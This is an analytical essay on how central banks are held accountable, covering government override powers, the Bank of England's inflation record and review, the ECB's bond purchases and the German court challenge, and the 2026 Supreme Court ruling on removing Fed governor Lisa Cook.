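Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank orders about monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The Treasury has to consult the governor first and put the order before Parliament. The order expires after 28 days unless both the Commons and the Lords approve it, and after three months even if they do. While it lasts, the Bank's legal duty to keep prices stable does not apply. No government has used the power.

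The Act does not define "extreme economic circumstances". In October 2022, with mortgage rates rising quickly, Tax Research UK (2022) argued that millions of households facing payments they could not afford met the test. Ministers only have to satisfy themselves that it is met, so the wording restrains them less than the need to win two votes in Parliament. Markets would restrain them too. The government's tax cuts had sharply raised its borrowing costs a few weeks earlier, and lenders worried about inflation would probably have charged even more if ministers had also taken over interest rates.

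Australia's override does not require an emergency and has no expiry date. Under section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959, the Treasurer and the central bank's board must first try to settle a disagreement. If they fail, the board sends the Treasurer a statement of its view, and the government can then order the policy it prefers. The government must accept responsibility for the policy and, within 15 sitting days, give Parliament the order, its own reasons and the board's statement. No Australian government has used this power either.

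In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended repealing the government's power to override the bank's interest-rate decisions, and Jim Chalmers, the Treasurer, included the repeal in a bill that November. Paul Keating and Peter Costello, former treasurers from opposing parties, objected that an elected government should keep the last word. In September 2024 the Greens, whose votes Chalmers needed in the Senate, demanded that he use the power to cut interest rates. He refused, but Parliament passed his other reforms in November 2024 only after he had agreed to leave the power in place.

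The Greens' demand shows the risk of an override that ministers may use at any time, since it gives other politicians something to bargain for. Yet no government has used the power in more than 60 years, though governments must often have wanted lower rates. Having to publish the central bank's objections next to their own reasons may have deterred them. British ministers would face similar embarrassment and a time limit, because British law treats them as the people likely to misuse the rate. A city council that kept the right to reverse its budget system's changes could follow the Australian rule and publish its reasons each time.

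### Two cuts in nine days

The committee can act between its eight scheduled meetings a year. On 10 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, it held a special meeting and cut the rate from 0.75% to 0.25%, announcing the cut early the next morning. On 19 March it met again, cut the rate to 0.1%, the lowest in the Bank's history, and agreed to buy another £200 billion of bonds. The regular meeting was due to finish on 25 March.

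Both times the committee published a short summary of its reasons on the day of the announcement. The Chancellor also had to approve a higher limit on the bond purchases, because the Treasury covers any losses on them. He did so the same day, which caused no noticeable delay. An unelected committee therefore decided the interest rate, and a minister approved the part that put taxpayers' money at risk.

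Elected politicians also acted quickly in March 2020. The Chancellor presented his annual Budget a few hours after the committee's first interest-rate cut, and on 20 March he promised to pay 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them. Parliament passed a long emergency law on the pandemic in six days. The committee's contribution was its reputation, built over 23 years, which allowed it to cut rates almost to zero without many people fearing that it had given up on inflation.

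### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Inflation rose above 3% in August 2021, reached 11.1% in October 2022 and stayed more than a percentage point above the target until April 2024. The committee left Bank Rate at 0.1% until December 2021, then raised it at 14 meetings in a row, to 5.25%. If the accountability routine can find and correct mistakes, it should have done so during this period.

The letters did little of this. In his first, in September 2021, Bailey expected inflation to rise slightly above 4% and then fall. Later letters discussed the UK's shortage of workers and the effect of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on energy prices. The letters met the Treasury's requirements, but they relied on the Bank's own forecasts, so they contained the same errors as the decisions they were meant to explain.

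MPs were better at exposing the problem than at solving it. In May 2022 Bailey told the Treasury Committee that about four-fifths of the overshoot of the inflation target came from energy and traded goods, which the Bank could not control. That may well have been right, but the Bank itself had calculated how much of the overshoot to excuse, as New Zealand's Reserve Bank used to. A year later he conceded to the same committee that the Bank had big lessons to learn. In July 2023 the Bank's governing board asked Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, to review its forecasting.

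The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee supported the Bank's independence and the 2% target in its November 2023 report, *Making an independent Bank of England work better*. But it said that too little diversity of opinion at the Bank had contributed to the mistakes, that governments had loaded the Bank's remits with extra aims such as climate policy, and that Parliament's scrutiny had not kept up with the Bank's growing power. The committee called this gap in scrutiny a democratic deficit and recommended that Parliament review the Bank's remit and performance every five years.

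Bernanke reported in April 2024 that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and private forecasters had done about as badly, mostly because nobody foresaw the shocks. He was more critical of the Bank's tools and methods. Staff used seriously outdated software, and the main economic model had significant shortcomings that they corrected by hand in increasingly complicated ways. The committee also relied too heavily on one central forecast. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including that the Bank replace its software and publish alternative scenarios showing how it would respond if the central forecast proved wrong.

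The Bank accepted the recommendations and has changed its publications. It began publishing members' individual statements in November 2025. Ormerod (2026) reports in *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor* that in spring 2026 the Bank published three scenarios for inflation, which differed mainly in the price of oil. In the worst of them, inflation peaked at 6%. But the review had to come from outside the annual cycle, because an MP could not have learned from the letters or the remit that the Bank was using old software.

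### Whether anyone paid for it

No member of the committee lost their job over the inflation. British law allows members to be removed if they stop attending meetings, go bankrupt or are unfit for the work, but has no equivalent of New Zealand's "inadequate performance" ground. Bailey's eight-year term runs until 2028.

Ministers could have refused to reappoint members who had been slow to raise interest rates, since each member's vote was published. In November 2021 only Dave Ramsden and Michael Saunders voted for a rise. Ramsden got a second term in 2022, while Saunders left that summer because he had already served two. Catherine Mann, who often wanted bigger rises, also got a second term, as did Swati Dhingra, who voted against most of the rises in 2023. The ministers who reappointed them either gave little weight to voting records or wanted a range of opinions on the committee. If voters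 punished anyone for the cost of living, it was the governing party, which lost the general election of July 2024 although ministers had not set interest rates since 1997.

In *A plea to enhance the Bank of England's accountability*, Juan Castañeda and Paola Romero note that a year before inflation peaked, the Bank's central forecast was for a peak of 4 to 5%, although the amount of money in the economy had been growing unusually fast since spring 2020. They ask who is responsible for the error, and whether readers can name any member of the rate-setting committee apart from the governor.

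There are good reasons not to dismiss anyone, however. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States and 10.6% in the euro area, so most of the rise had causes that no British official controlled. Punishing people for bad luck would also teach their successors to avoid blame, perhaps by copying other central banks, since shared mistakes are easier to excuse. But the British system has no way to decide how much of a miss was bad luck rather than bad judgement, except by asking the Bank or commissioning someone like Bernanke.

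Ormerod complained in 2026 that the committee had become too lenient towards the government. He counted one month in five years with inflation below 2%, and thought an immediate rise in interest rates to 5% would have been reasonable. He argued that the committee was behaving as if its job were to protect the economy and help the Chancellor. But the Act tells it to support growth and employment once prices are stable, and the 2013 remit lets it take time to return inflation to target. His evidence could therefore reflect either excessive leniency or the committee's use of the discretion ministers gave it. Outsiders have trouble telling which, because the target applies over "the medium term".

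On 24 September 2026 the Treasury Committee began some of the scrutiny the Lords wanted, opening an inquiry into three decades of independence with *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). Its questions include whether the Bank has exceeded its remit, whether ministers have undermined it, and whether the appointments process both protects the Bank and holds it to account. The committee notes that inflation has averaged 2.5% since 1997, against 7.3% in the 30 years before. This comparison overstates what independence achieved, because inflation had already settled between 2 and 3% from 1993, when Chancellors still set the rate but had adopted an inflation target.

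The Bank answered in December that the main principles should stay but the practical arrangements could improve. According to ABC Money, it told MPs that resetting the remit every year was unusual, as other countries might do so every five, and that open letters were relatively uncommon abroad. It also admitted that British ministers have somewhat more discretion over appointments than is usual in advanced economies. UA.News' *Bank of England defends its independence ahead of parliamentary review* adds that the Bank is considering publishing a strategy for responding to shocks, and that its forecasts put average inflation above 2% in every year from 2021 to 2027. A strategy written in advance would help with the problem Ormerod's case raises, because MPs could compare what the committee did with what it had promised.

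### What publicity does to a committee

More openness could make decisions worse if members stop speaking freely. The best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, whose rate-setting committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that nobody kept the recordings. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Henry Gonzalez, chairman of the House of Representatives' banking committee, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged that staff had kept typed transcripts. The rate-setting committee agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers therefore have word-for-word records of meetings from before and after members knew that the public would read what they said.

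In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used these records to study the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, the FOMC. They took every meeting Greenspan chaired, from 1987 to 2006, and used a statistical program to sort what members said into 40 topics. To separate the effect of publication from everything else that changed after 1993, they looked at whether new members changed more than experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers still have a reputation to make and care more about who is watching.

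The newcomers did change more. After 1993, they covered more topics and used more figures when discussing the state of the economy, which suggests that they prepared harder. But when discussing what to do about interest rates, they spoke up less, asked fewer questions and stayed closer to the subjects Greenspan talked about. In 2008, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had similarly found that members were less willing to voice disagreement once they knew that the transcripts would be published.

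Hansen and his colleagues also tried to work out which effect mattered more. They measured how often others later brought up the topics one member had raised, and found that newcomers became more influential after 1993. The extra preparation therefore seemed to outweigh the conformity. But influence over a conversation is an indirect measure of quality, and it doesn't show whether the Federal Reserve set better interest rates.

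Britain's disclosure rules are meant to make rate-setters prepare well without pushing them to conform. On Warsh's advice, the Bank publishes votes and minutes immediately but withholds the transcript of the final policy discussion for eight years, and it leaves the earlier, exploratory talks out of the transcripts. Votes are often split, which suggests that naming members has not frightened them into agreement. Each member has to defend their own vote to MPs, so siding with the governor protects them less from criticism than it might elsewhere.

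### How well legislators ask

Hearings work only if legislators ask good questions, and researchers have found the questions better than their reputation. *Central banks in parliaments* (2020), by Nicolò Fraccaroli, Alessandro Giovannini and Jean-François Jamet, analysed the text of hearings with the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve from 1999 to 2019. Legislators mostly asked about the goals set in law. Their tone was more negative when inflation was further from target and when the economic outlook was more uncertain, and they talked less about prices when unemployment was high. This suggests that they were reacting to results, but an analysis of topics and tone cannot show whether their questions exposed anything.

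The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey has studied how legislators question central bankers. In *Deliberating American Monetary Policy* (2013), she found that members of Congress often spent their time with the Federal Reserve's chair on matters other than monetary policy, such as taxes and spending. Her later book on British hearings, *Deliberative Accountability in Parliamentary Committees* (2022), found that MPs questioned central bankers in a less partisan way than they questioned ministers about the budget, and that the two sides responded more to each other's arguments. This is probably because central bankers don't run against MPs in elections. Their insulation from elections weakens the penalties for failure, but it may also improve the questioning.

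The number of decisions also matters. The Bank's rate-setters make eight decisions a year and the Treasury Committee holds about four hearings, so each hearing has about two decisions to cover. If a council questioned the people running a weekly budget system just as often, it would have 13 rounds of changes to cover each time. It could not examine them one by one and would have to ask about the rules the system follows when it moves money.

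## The European Central Bank's bond purchases and the limits of a mandate

Elected politicians would find it harder to correct the European Central Bank (ECB) than the central banks of New Zealand or Britain. New Zealand's parliament removed its central bank's employment goal with an ordinary law, and British ministers restate the inflation target every year. The ECB's independence and its main goal, stable prices, are written into the treaties of the European Union. All 27 member governments must agree to a treaty change, and each country must then ratify it, which in Ireland usually means a referendum. Sweden or Poland could therefore block a new mandate for the ECB, although neither uses the euro.

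The treaty forbids the bank to take instructions from any government, and politicians cannot override its decisions. The Governing Council makes those decisions and consists of six executives and the heads of the euro countries' national central banks. National leaders appoint the executives for a single eight-year term, and only the EU's court can remove one, at the bank's request.

The treaty also doesn't define stable prices. The ECB's Governing Council defined them itself in press releases, as inflation below 2% in 1998 and "below, but close to, 2%" in 2003. In 2021 it changed the target to exactly 2%. It has nearly as much freedom over its methods. The law that used to govern Germany's Bundesbank listed in detail what the bank could trade, but, as van 't Klooster points out, the ECB's council can adopt new methods of monetary control by a two-thirds vote.

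The one easier route is ordinary legislation, which the European Parliament and the member governments can use to amend some articles of the bank's statute, including the article on trading in financial markets. They have never used it to limit bond purchases, and the process can begin only with a recommendation from the bank or a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

### Two trillion euros of government debt

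In early 2015 prices in the euro area were falling slightly, and the ECB had already cut its interest rates to around zero. In March it began the Public Sector Purchase Programme, a form of quantitative easing. National central banks bought government bonds from banks, insurers and funds, and paid with newly created money.

The purchases lowered long-term interest rates by raising the price of bonds. Suppose a government promises to pay €100 in ten years. An investor who buys that promise for €82 earns about 2% a year. If central banks bid the price up to €90.50, the next buyer earns only 1%. The government can then borrow at about 1%, and investors who have sold their bonds look for better returns in shares, company bonds and property.

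The treaty bans the ECB from lending to governments, so the bank bought only bonds that investors already held. It limited itself to a third of any bond issue and divided its purchases among countries roughly by population and economic size. By November 2019 it had accumulated €2,088 billion in bonds, according to *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the German Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its ruling. That was about €6,000 per euro area resident.

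Governments were the first to gain from the bond purchases. Fabian Eser and colleagues at the ECB estimated in 2019 that all the bank's asset purchases together had cut ten-year interest rates by about 0.95 percentage points. A government that refinances €100 billion of debt at rates that much lower pays nearly €1 billion less in interest each year.

House prices also rose, by about a quarter in Germany between 2015 and 2019. Cheap mortgages contributed, but prices had been climbing since 2010 and the big cities were short of homes, so the bank caused only part of the rise. Savers lost purchasing power, about €120 a year for someone with €10,000 in an account that paid no interest, at the average inflation rate of 2016 to 2019.

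Other people found work because firms could borrow cheaply. Michele Lenza and Jiri Slacalek, also at the ECB, estimated in 2018 that the purchases had hardly changed wealth inequality but had reduced income inequality, because many of the people who got jobs came from poorer households. Their estimate covers broad groups, however, and a tenant in Munich with a steady job and a savings account may have borne only the costs.

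### Two courts disagree

More than 1,700 Germans complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that their government and parliament had failed to stop the ECB. The best known were Bernd Lucke, an economist who had founded the right-wing party AfD, and Peter Gauweiler, a conservative politician, according to PISM's *German Constitutional Court Undermines ECB Policy and Criticizes CJEU Judgment* (2020). Their argument started from the right to vote. Germans elect a parliament, which gave the EU limited powers by ratifying its treaties. If an EU body takes more power than it received, German votes count for less.

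In July 2017 the German court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to *On-going judicial dialogue and the powers of the ECB*, the German court had done this only once before, in a case Gauweiler brought over an earlier ECB promise to buy bonds.

On 11 December 2018, the EU court ruled in *Weiss*, a case named after another complainant, that the purchases were within the ECB's mandate and did not amount to lending to governments, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018). The judges reasoned that any measure strong enough to affect inflation also affects jobs and government borrowing, so foreseeable side effects do not by themselves take a measure outside monetary policy. Because economists disagree about forecasts of such effects, the court would intervene only if the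 bank had made a "manifest" error. Lucke called the ruling "frightening", according to the ECR Group's *Lucke* (2018). The ECB stopped adding to its holdings that month, for reasons unrelated to the ruling, and started again in November 2019.

On 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow the EU court, as Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020) reported. It agreed that the ECB had not illegally financed governments. But it held that the bank had exceeded its powers because it had neither assessed nor shown that the purchases were proportionate, meaning that their benefits justified their harms. The court said the bank should have weighed effects such as losses for savers, gains for property owners, the survival of companies that were no longer viable, and cheap credit that governments might come to depend on.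 It called the EU court's review "not comprehensible" and said that the EU judges had exceeded their own powers by accepting so little justification from the bank.

The German judges objected that nobody could tell whether the ECB had considered if its bond purchases did more harm than good, though they did not say that the purchases had. They gave the bank three months to show that it had considered this. If it failed, the Bundesbank, the programme's largest buyer, would have to stop taking part and plan to sell the bonds it held.

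The ECB (2020) replied the same day that it took note of the German court's ruling and remained fully committed to its mandate. Three days later the EU court restated that only it could find an EU institution in breach of EU law, and the president of the European Commission soon agreed, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. The German judges had themselves accepted that EU law could fragment if every country's courts readily ruled on whether EU acts were valid.

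The ruling also fits awkwardly with the mandate. Under the treaty, the ECB must put stable prices first and support other economic policies only where they do not conflict with that goal. A bank that gave up on its inflation target because savers were losing too much would be putting their losses ahead of stable prices.

### What the demand for reasons achieved

The ECB gave its reasons within two months. Its Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of bond purchases at its meeting on 3 and 4 June 2020, and the ECB published an account on 25 June. The ECB also let the Bundesbank pass eight confidential documents to the German finance ministry. Members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, could read them in its Secret Records Office from the last weekend of June. On 2 July a large majority of the Bundestag, with the AfD against, declared that the ECB had met the court's requirements.

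The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) records that four members from the parties that had proposed the resolution objected. The documents were in English, some were still secret, and the four thought the documents did not show what the court had asked for. Their colleagues had taken less than a week to judge five years of purchases. In August the Bundesbank told one of the complainants that three documents remained classified, so the complainants, who had won the case, could not check the answer.

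Some of the complainants went back to court and lost in April 2021. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021) explains that the government and parliament had wide discretion over how to respond and had clearly taken some action. The judges did not decide whether the ECB's proportionality assessment met their standard in every respect. The European Commission then opened proceedings against Germany over the 2020 ruling, and closed them in December 2021 after the German government promised to use all the means it had to prevent another such ruling.

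The ECB's June meeting kept its purchases at €20 billion a month, plus an extra €120 billion by the end of the year. But the bank did change how it explains its decisions. In its 2021 strategy, it promised to evaluate proportionality and possible side effects when making them. When it created another bond-buying tool in July 2022, it said it would use the tool only after judging its use proportionate.

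Bündnis Bürgerwille's *What remains of the "right to democracy"?*, from a group that campaigned against the purchases, concedes that a different culture has taken hold in the Governing Council. It also repeats the economist Volker Wieland's worry that "only a long essay" might now be enough. That worry seems justified, because the court never said what answer would fail, and there is no common scale for comparing a Munich saver's losses with a Spanish builder's new job. An author who knows the conclusion in advance can always find a way to balance them. But the duty to weigh these effects may still discourage officials from proposing measures they could not defend, an effect outsiders would never see.

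A city that imposed the same duty on its budget system would have a worse version of this problem. A language model can easily write a fluent page weighing bus passengers against debt-advice clients for each of the year's 52 changes. The council would learn more from a forecast it could check later, such as how many passengers will lose their last bus home. It would also need somebody with the time and power to reject a bad answer. The German case took five years, and the system would make 260 changes in that time.

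### Van 't Klooster on what governments authorized

The German ruling required the ECB to weigh side effects, which assumes that central bankers are the right people to weigh them. Van 't Klooster doubts this, although he accepts delegation in principle. He rejects the economist Paul Samuelson's 1964 statement to the US Congress that American life had no place for a central bank answerable only to itself. He argues that, applied consistently, this principle would also abolish competition authorities and stop generals from running a war. He adds that it would even weaken democracy, because voters who wanted an independent central bank could not have one.

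By his test of whether delegation serves the government's own aims, governments had a plausible case for delegating before the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks had one main instrument, the short-term interest rate, which was too blunt to favour particular groups reliably. Most people agreed on low inflation, so a government lost little by giving up control of the rate. In return, it got officials who were more patient than ministers and knew more about the economy.

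The crisis tools were different because the bank could direct them at particular countries and companies. The ECB bought €185 billion of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish bonds, and wrote to heads of government with advice on matters such as labour law. Later the national central banks bought company bonds, including those of German carmakers, Spanish and Italian oil and gas firms, the airline Ryanair and an Austrian gambling company. A government that controlled such tools could have used them for its own policies, so governments gave up much more by delegating them.

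The officials' qualifications also suited the new work less well. Van 't Klooster cites data on 20 central banks in rich countries between 1950 and 2000, where 95% of board members were men and 47% had never worked outside finance or the civil service. Because of their mandate, central bankers who care about inequality have to present their concern as an argument about inflation. When they publish their reasons, they often show that a policy is permitted without explaining why they chose it. The ECB's answer to the German court is open to the same criticism.

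He concludes that the old reasons for independence no longer cover what central banks do, so elected governments should either give new reasons or change the arrangement. They could write fuller mandates, take a larger part in choosing the instruments, or recruit more widely, and he leaves that choice to them. He does not claim that the ECB broke the law, and he accepts that governments might have made the same choices at the height of the crisis.

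His test is hard to apply to the euro area, which has no single government whose aims the bank could serve. In 2015 Italy's government gained from cheaper borrowing. The following year Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, blamed the ECB's low interest rates for half of the AfD's success in regional elections. If these governments had needed to agree on each purchase, the bank might have bought nothing while prices fell. This supports delegation, but it also means the bank chose between countries whose voters wanted different things.

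### Monnet's European Credit Council

In *The Democratic Challenge of Central Bank Credit Policies*, the economic historian Éric Monnet proposes a remedy that would not change the treaty. He compares a central bank to an insurer that protects banks and the state when money runs short, and argues that a mandate, like an insurance contract, cannot foresee every emergency. He therefore disagrees with Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England who wants legislatures to settle the political choices in advance. If they cannot, Monnet argues, the bank's legitimacy has to come partly from continuing debate about what it does.

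The ECB currently has more expertise to draw on in that debate than the European Parliament does. The bank employs more than 400 economists. Parliament questions the bank's president every quarter with the help of reports, usually four, from outside economists. Monnet's European Credit Council would give Parliament comparable expertise, perhaps on the model of the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses budgets for the US Congress. It would analyse the effects of different policies and how the bank's decisions fit with the EU's other lending, such as loans for clean energy.

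The council could not overrule the ECB, but it would shift the burden of proof to the bank. If Parliament proposed, say, cheap central bank loans for green investment, the bank would have to show why the loans would endanger stable prices. Monnet expects the bank to take this seriously because the EU court could count a poor answer against it in a later case.

The political theorist Leah Downey, in *Democratic Central Banking*, thinks this leaves out the main thing democracy requires, which is that citizens can steer policy through the people they elect. Otherwise, officials can debate well and then do as they like. She points to the Federal Reserve, which toured the United States in 2019 to hear the public's opinions of its strategy but did not invite Congress, the one body that could have forced it to change. She would strengthen legislatures' power over monetary policy first, and expects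 better debate to follow, because people inform themselves when their decisions count.

Other critics also disagree with each other. In *The Power of Coordination and Deliberation*, Monnet reports that Nathan Coombs fears the council would encourage unelected planners, while Matthias Thiemann thinks it would be too weak to challenge central banks. Mattia Lupi, who studied Italy's post-war credit council, found little real debate there and wonders what a new council would do if the bank stayed independent. Agnieszka Smoleńska and van 't Klooster support the idea.

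Monnet replies that legal control matters less than Downey supposes. Britain's government gained the legal power to set interest rates in 1946, yet it reorganized credit less than France, which left its central bank's charter unchanged. Monnet also wants to keep control of interest rates from politicians, who might use it to win elections.

The German dispute partly supports both Downey and Monnet. Years of quarterly hearings had not led the ECB to publish its weighing of costs and benefits, but it did so seven weeks after a court threatened to pull the Bundesbank out of the programme. Downey is right that the threat mattered. But when the Bundestag had to judge the ECB's answer, its members had no independent estimate to compare it with, and Monnet's council could have supplied one.

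### The bank's defence

The ECB argues first that voters' representatives did authorize it. Every national parliament approved the treaty, including its vague wording, and the EU court has upheld the bank's major bond programmes. The court's rulings show that the purchases were lawful, which van 't Klooster doesn't dispute, but not that governments in the 1990s intended anything like them.

Its second argument is that the purchases worked. The ECB concluded at its June 2020 meeting that they had contributed greatly to both growth and inflation. The bank's own economists estimated that its measures from 2014 onwards, which also included negative interest rates and cheap loans to banks, had raised the euro area's output by about 2.5 to 3% by the end of 2019. Even if the true effect was half as large, it would be hard to argue that the purchases did the euro area as a whole more harm than good,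 though some savers and tenants lost out.

The bank's president, Christine Lagarde, also defended its independence in more general terms in a January 2025 lecture, *Central bank independence in an era of volatility*, arguing that political pressure on central banks makes economies less stable. When the bank updated its strategy that June, it kept bond purchases among its tools and repeated its commitment to consider side effects.

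The best evidence in the ECB's favour comes from after 2021. Germany's constitutional court had warned that the bank might become unable to stop supporting indebted governments. When inflation rose, the ECB ended its net purchases, raised its deposit rate from −0.5% to 4% between July 2022 and September 2023, and began to let its bond holdings shrink, even though governments had to pay much more to borrow. In July 2022 it also created a tool for buying the bonds of a country whose borrowing costs rise without good cause, which suggests that the worry had not entirely gone, but inflation was back near 2% in 2025.

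The rate rises also revealed a cost of the purchases. The Bundesbank held bonds that paid almost nothing, and it now had to pay commercial banks up to 4% on the money it had created to buy them. It lost €19.2 billion in 2024, its first annual loss since 1979, and warned that it would have no profits to pass to the German government for years. This leaves the Bundestag with less to spend because of decisions it could not make or reverse.

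## The attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor, 2025–2026

Only a court can remove an ECB executive, but an American president can remove a Federal Reserve governor himself if he has "cause", which the law does not define. In August 2025, after months of demanding lower interest rates, Donald Trump became the first president in the Fed's 111-year history to try. Judges have since been working out how far the "cause" requirement protects governors.

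### Seven seats and one word

The Federal Reserve Board has seven governors. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and a full term lasts 14 years. One term ends every two years, so a president who filled only expired terms would appoint two governors in four years and need eight years to appoint a majority. Many governors leave early, however, so presidents fill more seats than that.

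The seven governors vote on interest rates alongside the heads of five regional Federal Reserve banks, whom the president does not choose. Four governors have only four of the twelve votes, but together they form a majority of the board, which sets the rate that banks earn on their accounts at the Federal Reserve and approves the appointment of the regional heads.

The law gives the president no override like those in New Zealand, Britain and Australia. A president who wants lower rates has to persuade the committee, ask Congress for a new law, or change who sits on the board.

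### Five days in August 2025

Lisa Cook, an economist, joined the board in 2022 under President Joe Biden, and her current term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the head of the federal agency that oversees housing finance, posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she became a governor, she had told lenders that each of two properties was her main home, a claim that can get a borrower a lower interest rate. Less than half an hour later Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!", according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). On 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter.

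Cook denied fraud and sued. Her lawyers called the paperwork an "inadvertent error" and said other documents described one of the properties as a vacation home (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). In June 2026 there was still no sign of a criminal investigation moving forward, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*.

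Trump argued in his letter that the public must be able to trust the honesty of people who set policy. That is a reasonable standard, and Charlotte Hogg left the Bank of England over something less serious than fraud. But MPs published their findings about Hogg before she left, whereas Cook had five days and no hearing. Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, told the judge that cause, for this president, "means she won't go along with an interest rate drop", according to CBS News' *Judge grapples with Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook as Fed governor*.

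The makeup of the board made his suspicion plausible. Trump had appointed two of the seven governors in his first term and was about to fill a third seat, so Cook's seat would have given him a majority. For the third seat he chose Stephen Miran, the chair of his Council of Economic Advisers. In a report he co-wrote in 2024, Miran had called the Federal Reserve's independence an outdated "shibboleth" and proposed shorter terms to give presidents more influence. He told senators that he would think independently, but that he might take leave from his White House post instead of resigning while he served as a governor (Mena, 2025, *Trump’s Fed pick grilled over his ability to distance himself*). At his first meeting, in September 2025, he was the only member to vote for a half-point rate cut instead of a quarter-point one.

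In January 2026, Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served subpoenas on the bank and threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony to Congress about renovating its offices. He said the real reason was that the bank had not followed the president's wishes on interest rates. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, refused to support any new nominee to the board until the matter ended. In March, federal judge James Boasberg threw out the subpoenas as a pretext. Prosecutors later dropped the inquiry, and in May the Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh as Powell's successor. The White House had faced pressure from both the ruling and Tillis, whose vote it needed.

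### Two rulings on the same day

Cook stayed in office and kept voting because a district judge blocked her removal in September 2025 and the appeals court refused to suspend the order. The Supreme Court decided her case on 29 June 2026, together with one about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions.

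The FTC case began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed the commission's two remaining Democrats. He told them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional. It also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of such agencies.

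Roberts reasoned that the Constitution's framers gave executive power to one person so that voters would know whom to blame. The president cannot do the work alone, and Roberts argued that officials can "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can dismiss them (quoted in Texas Standard).

Cook won 5–4. The government argued that judges could not review the president's idea of cause, that cause covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, and that courts could not keep a dismissed governor in office while the case was pending. Roberts replied that accepting any of these arguments would in effect let presidents dismiss governors at will.

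He also rejected Cook's view that cause meant only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the job, and instead set a "substantial threshold." Under his standard, judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether it shows unfitness or is an excuse to install someone more agreeable. Otherwise, he wrote, any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would be aware of that risk when they voted.

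The Court did not decide whether a false statement on a mortgage form would meet this threshold. Cook won because Trump had not given her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Written exchanges would have been enough. Roberts confirmed in a footnote that the president could try again. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official quoted in News From The States, called the ruling "cold comfort" because it was so close and rested on procedure.

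### The president's claim and the Court's exception

The case for presidential control is stronger than the mortgage allegation. Raising interest rates puts some people out of work, and voters who object cannot vote against the governors who chose to do it. They can punish only the president's party. The committee raised rates against Trump's wishes in September 2026, seven weeks before his party faced the midterm elections. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented in Cook's case, argued that a board independent of the president is also independent of the voters. He wrote that people may think experts run the economy better, but the Constitution established government by the people.

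The majority relied on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, and its directors answered to private shareholders. The Second Bank followed in 1816, and the president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the First Bank, had warned that mere suspicion of political control would weaken its credit when the country needed it most. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's renewal in 1832, and the country suffered five major financial panics before Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve belongs to this tradition and must both be and appear independent.

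Thomas called the comparison between the Federal Reserve and the early banks false because those banks did not set monetary policy, regulate other banks or rescue them in a panic. The designers of the Federal Reserve admired Germany's Reichsbank and thought they were breaking with American practice. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the FTC ruling, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions and asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. She would not have decided the constitutional question, since the government had not raised it.

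In her dissent in the FTC case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that commissioners exercise powers that come from Congress, and that protecting them from removal stops presidents from using agencies to punish enemies and reward friends, according to *A President Unbound*, an essay on the *California Law Review*'s site. Her argument would protect the Federal Reserve without any appeal to its special history, but it would also protect many agencies that ministers in other countries would expect to control.

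Thomas and Barrett have the stronger historical argument, because a privately owned bank that handled the government's deposits is a weak precedent for a board that manages the whole economy. The economic argument for insulation, that even well-meaning politicians are tempted to break a promise of low inflation, explains the Court's exception better than the history does. But it is narrower than the exception, since it covers interest rates but not obviously the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. Roberts touched on the economic argument when he wrote that governments often favour short-term gains over long-term growth, and in a footnote he refused to promise that Congress could give the board new powers only loosely related to monetary policy.

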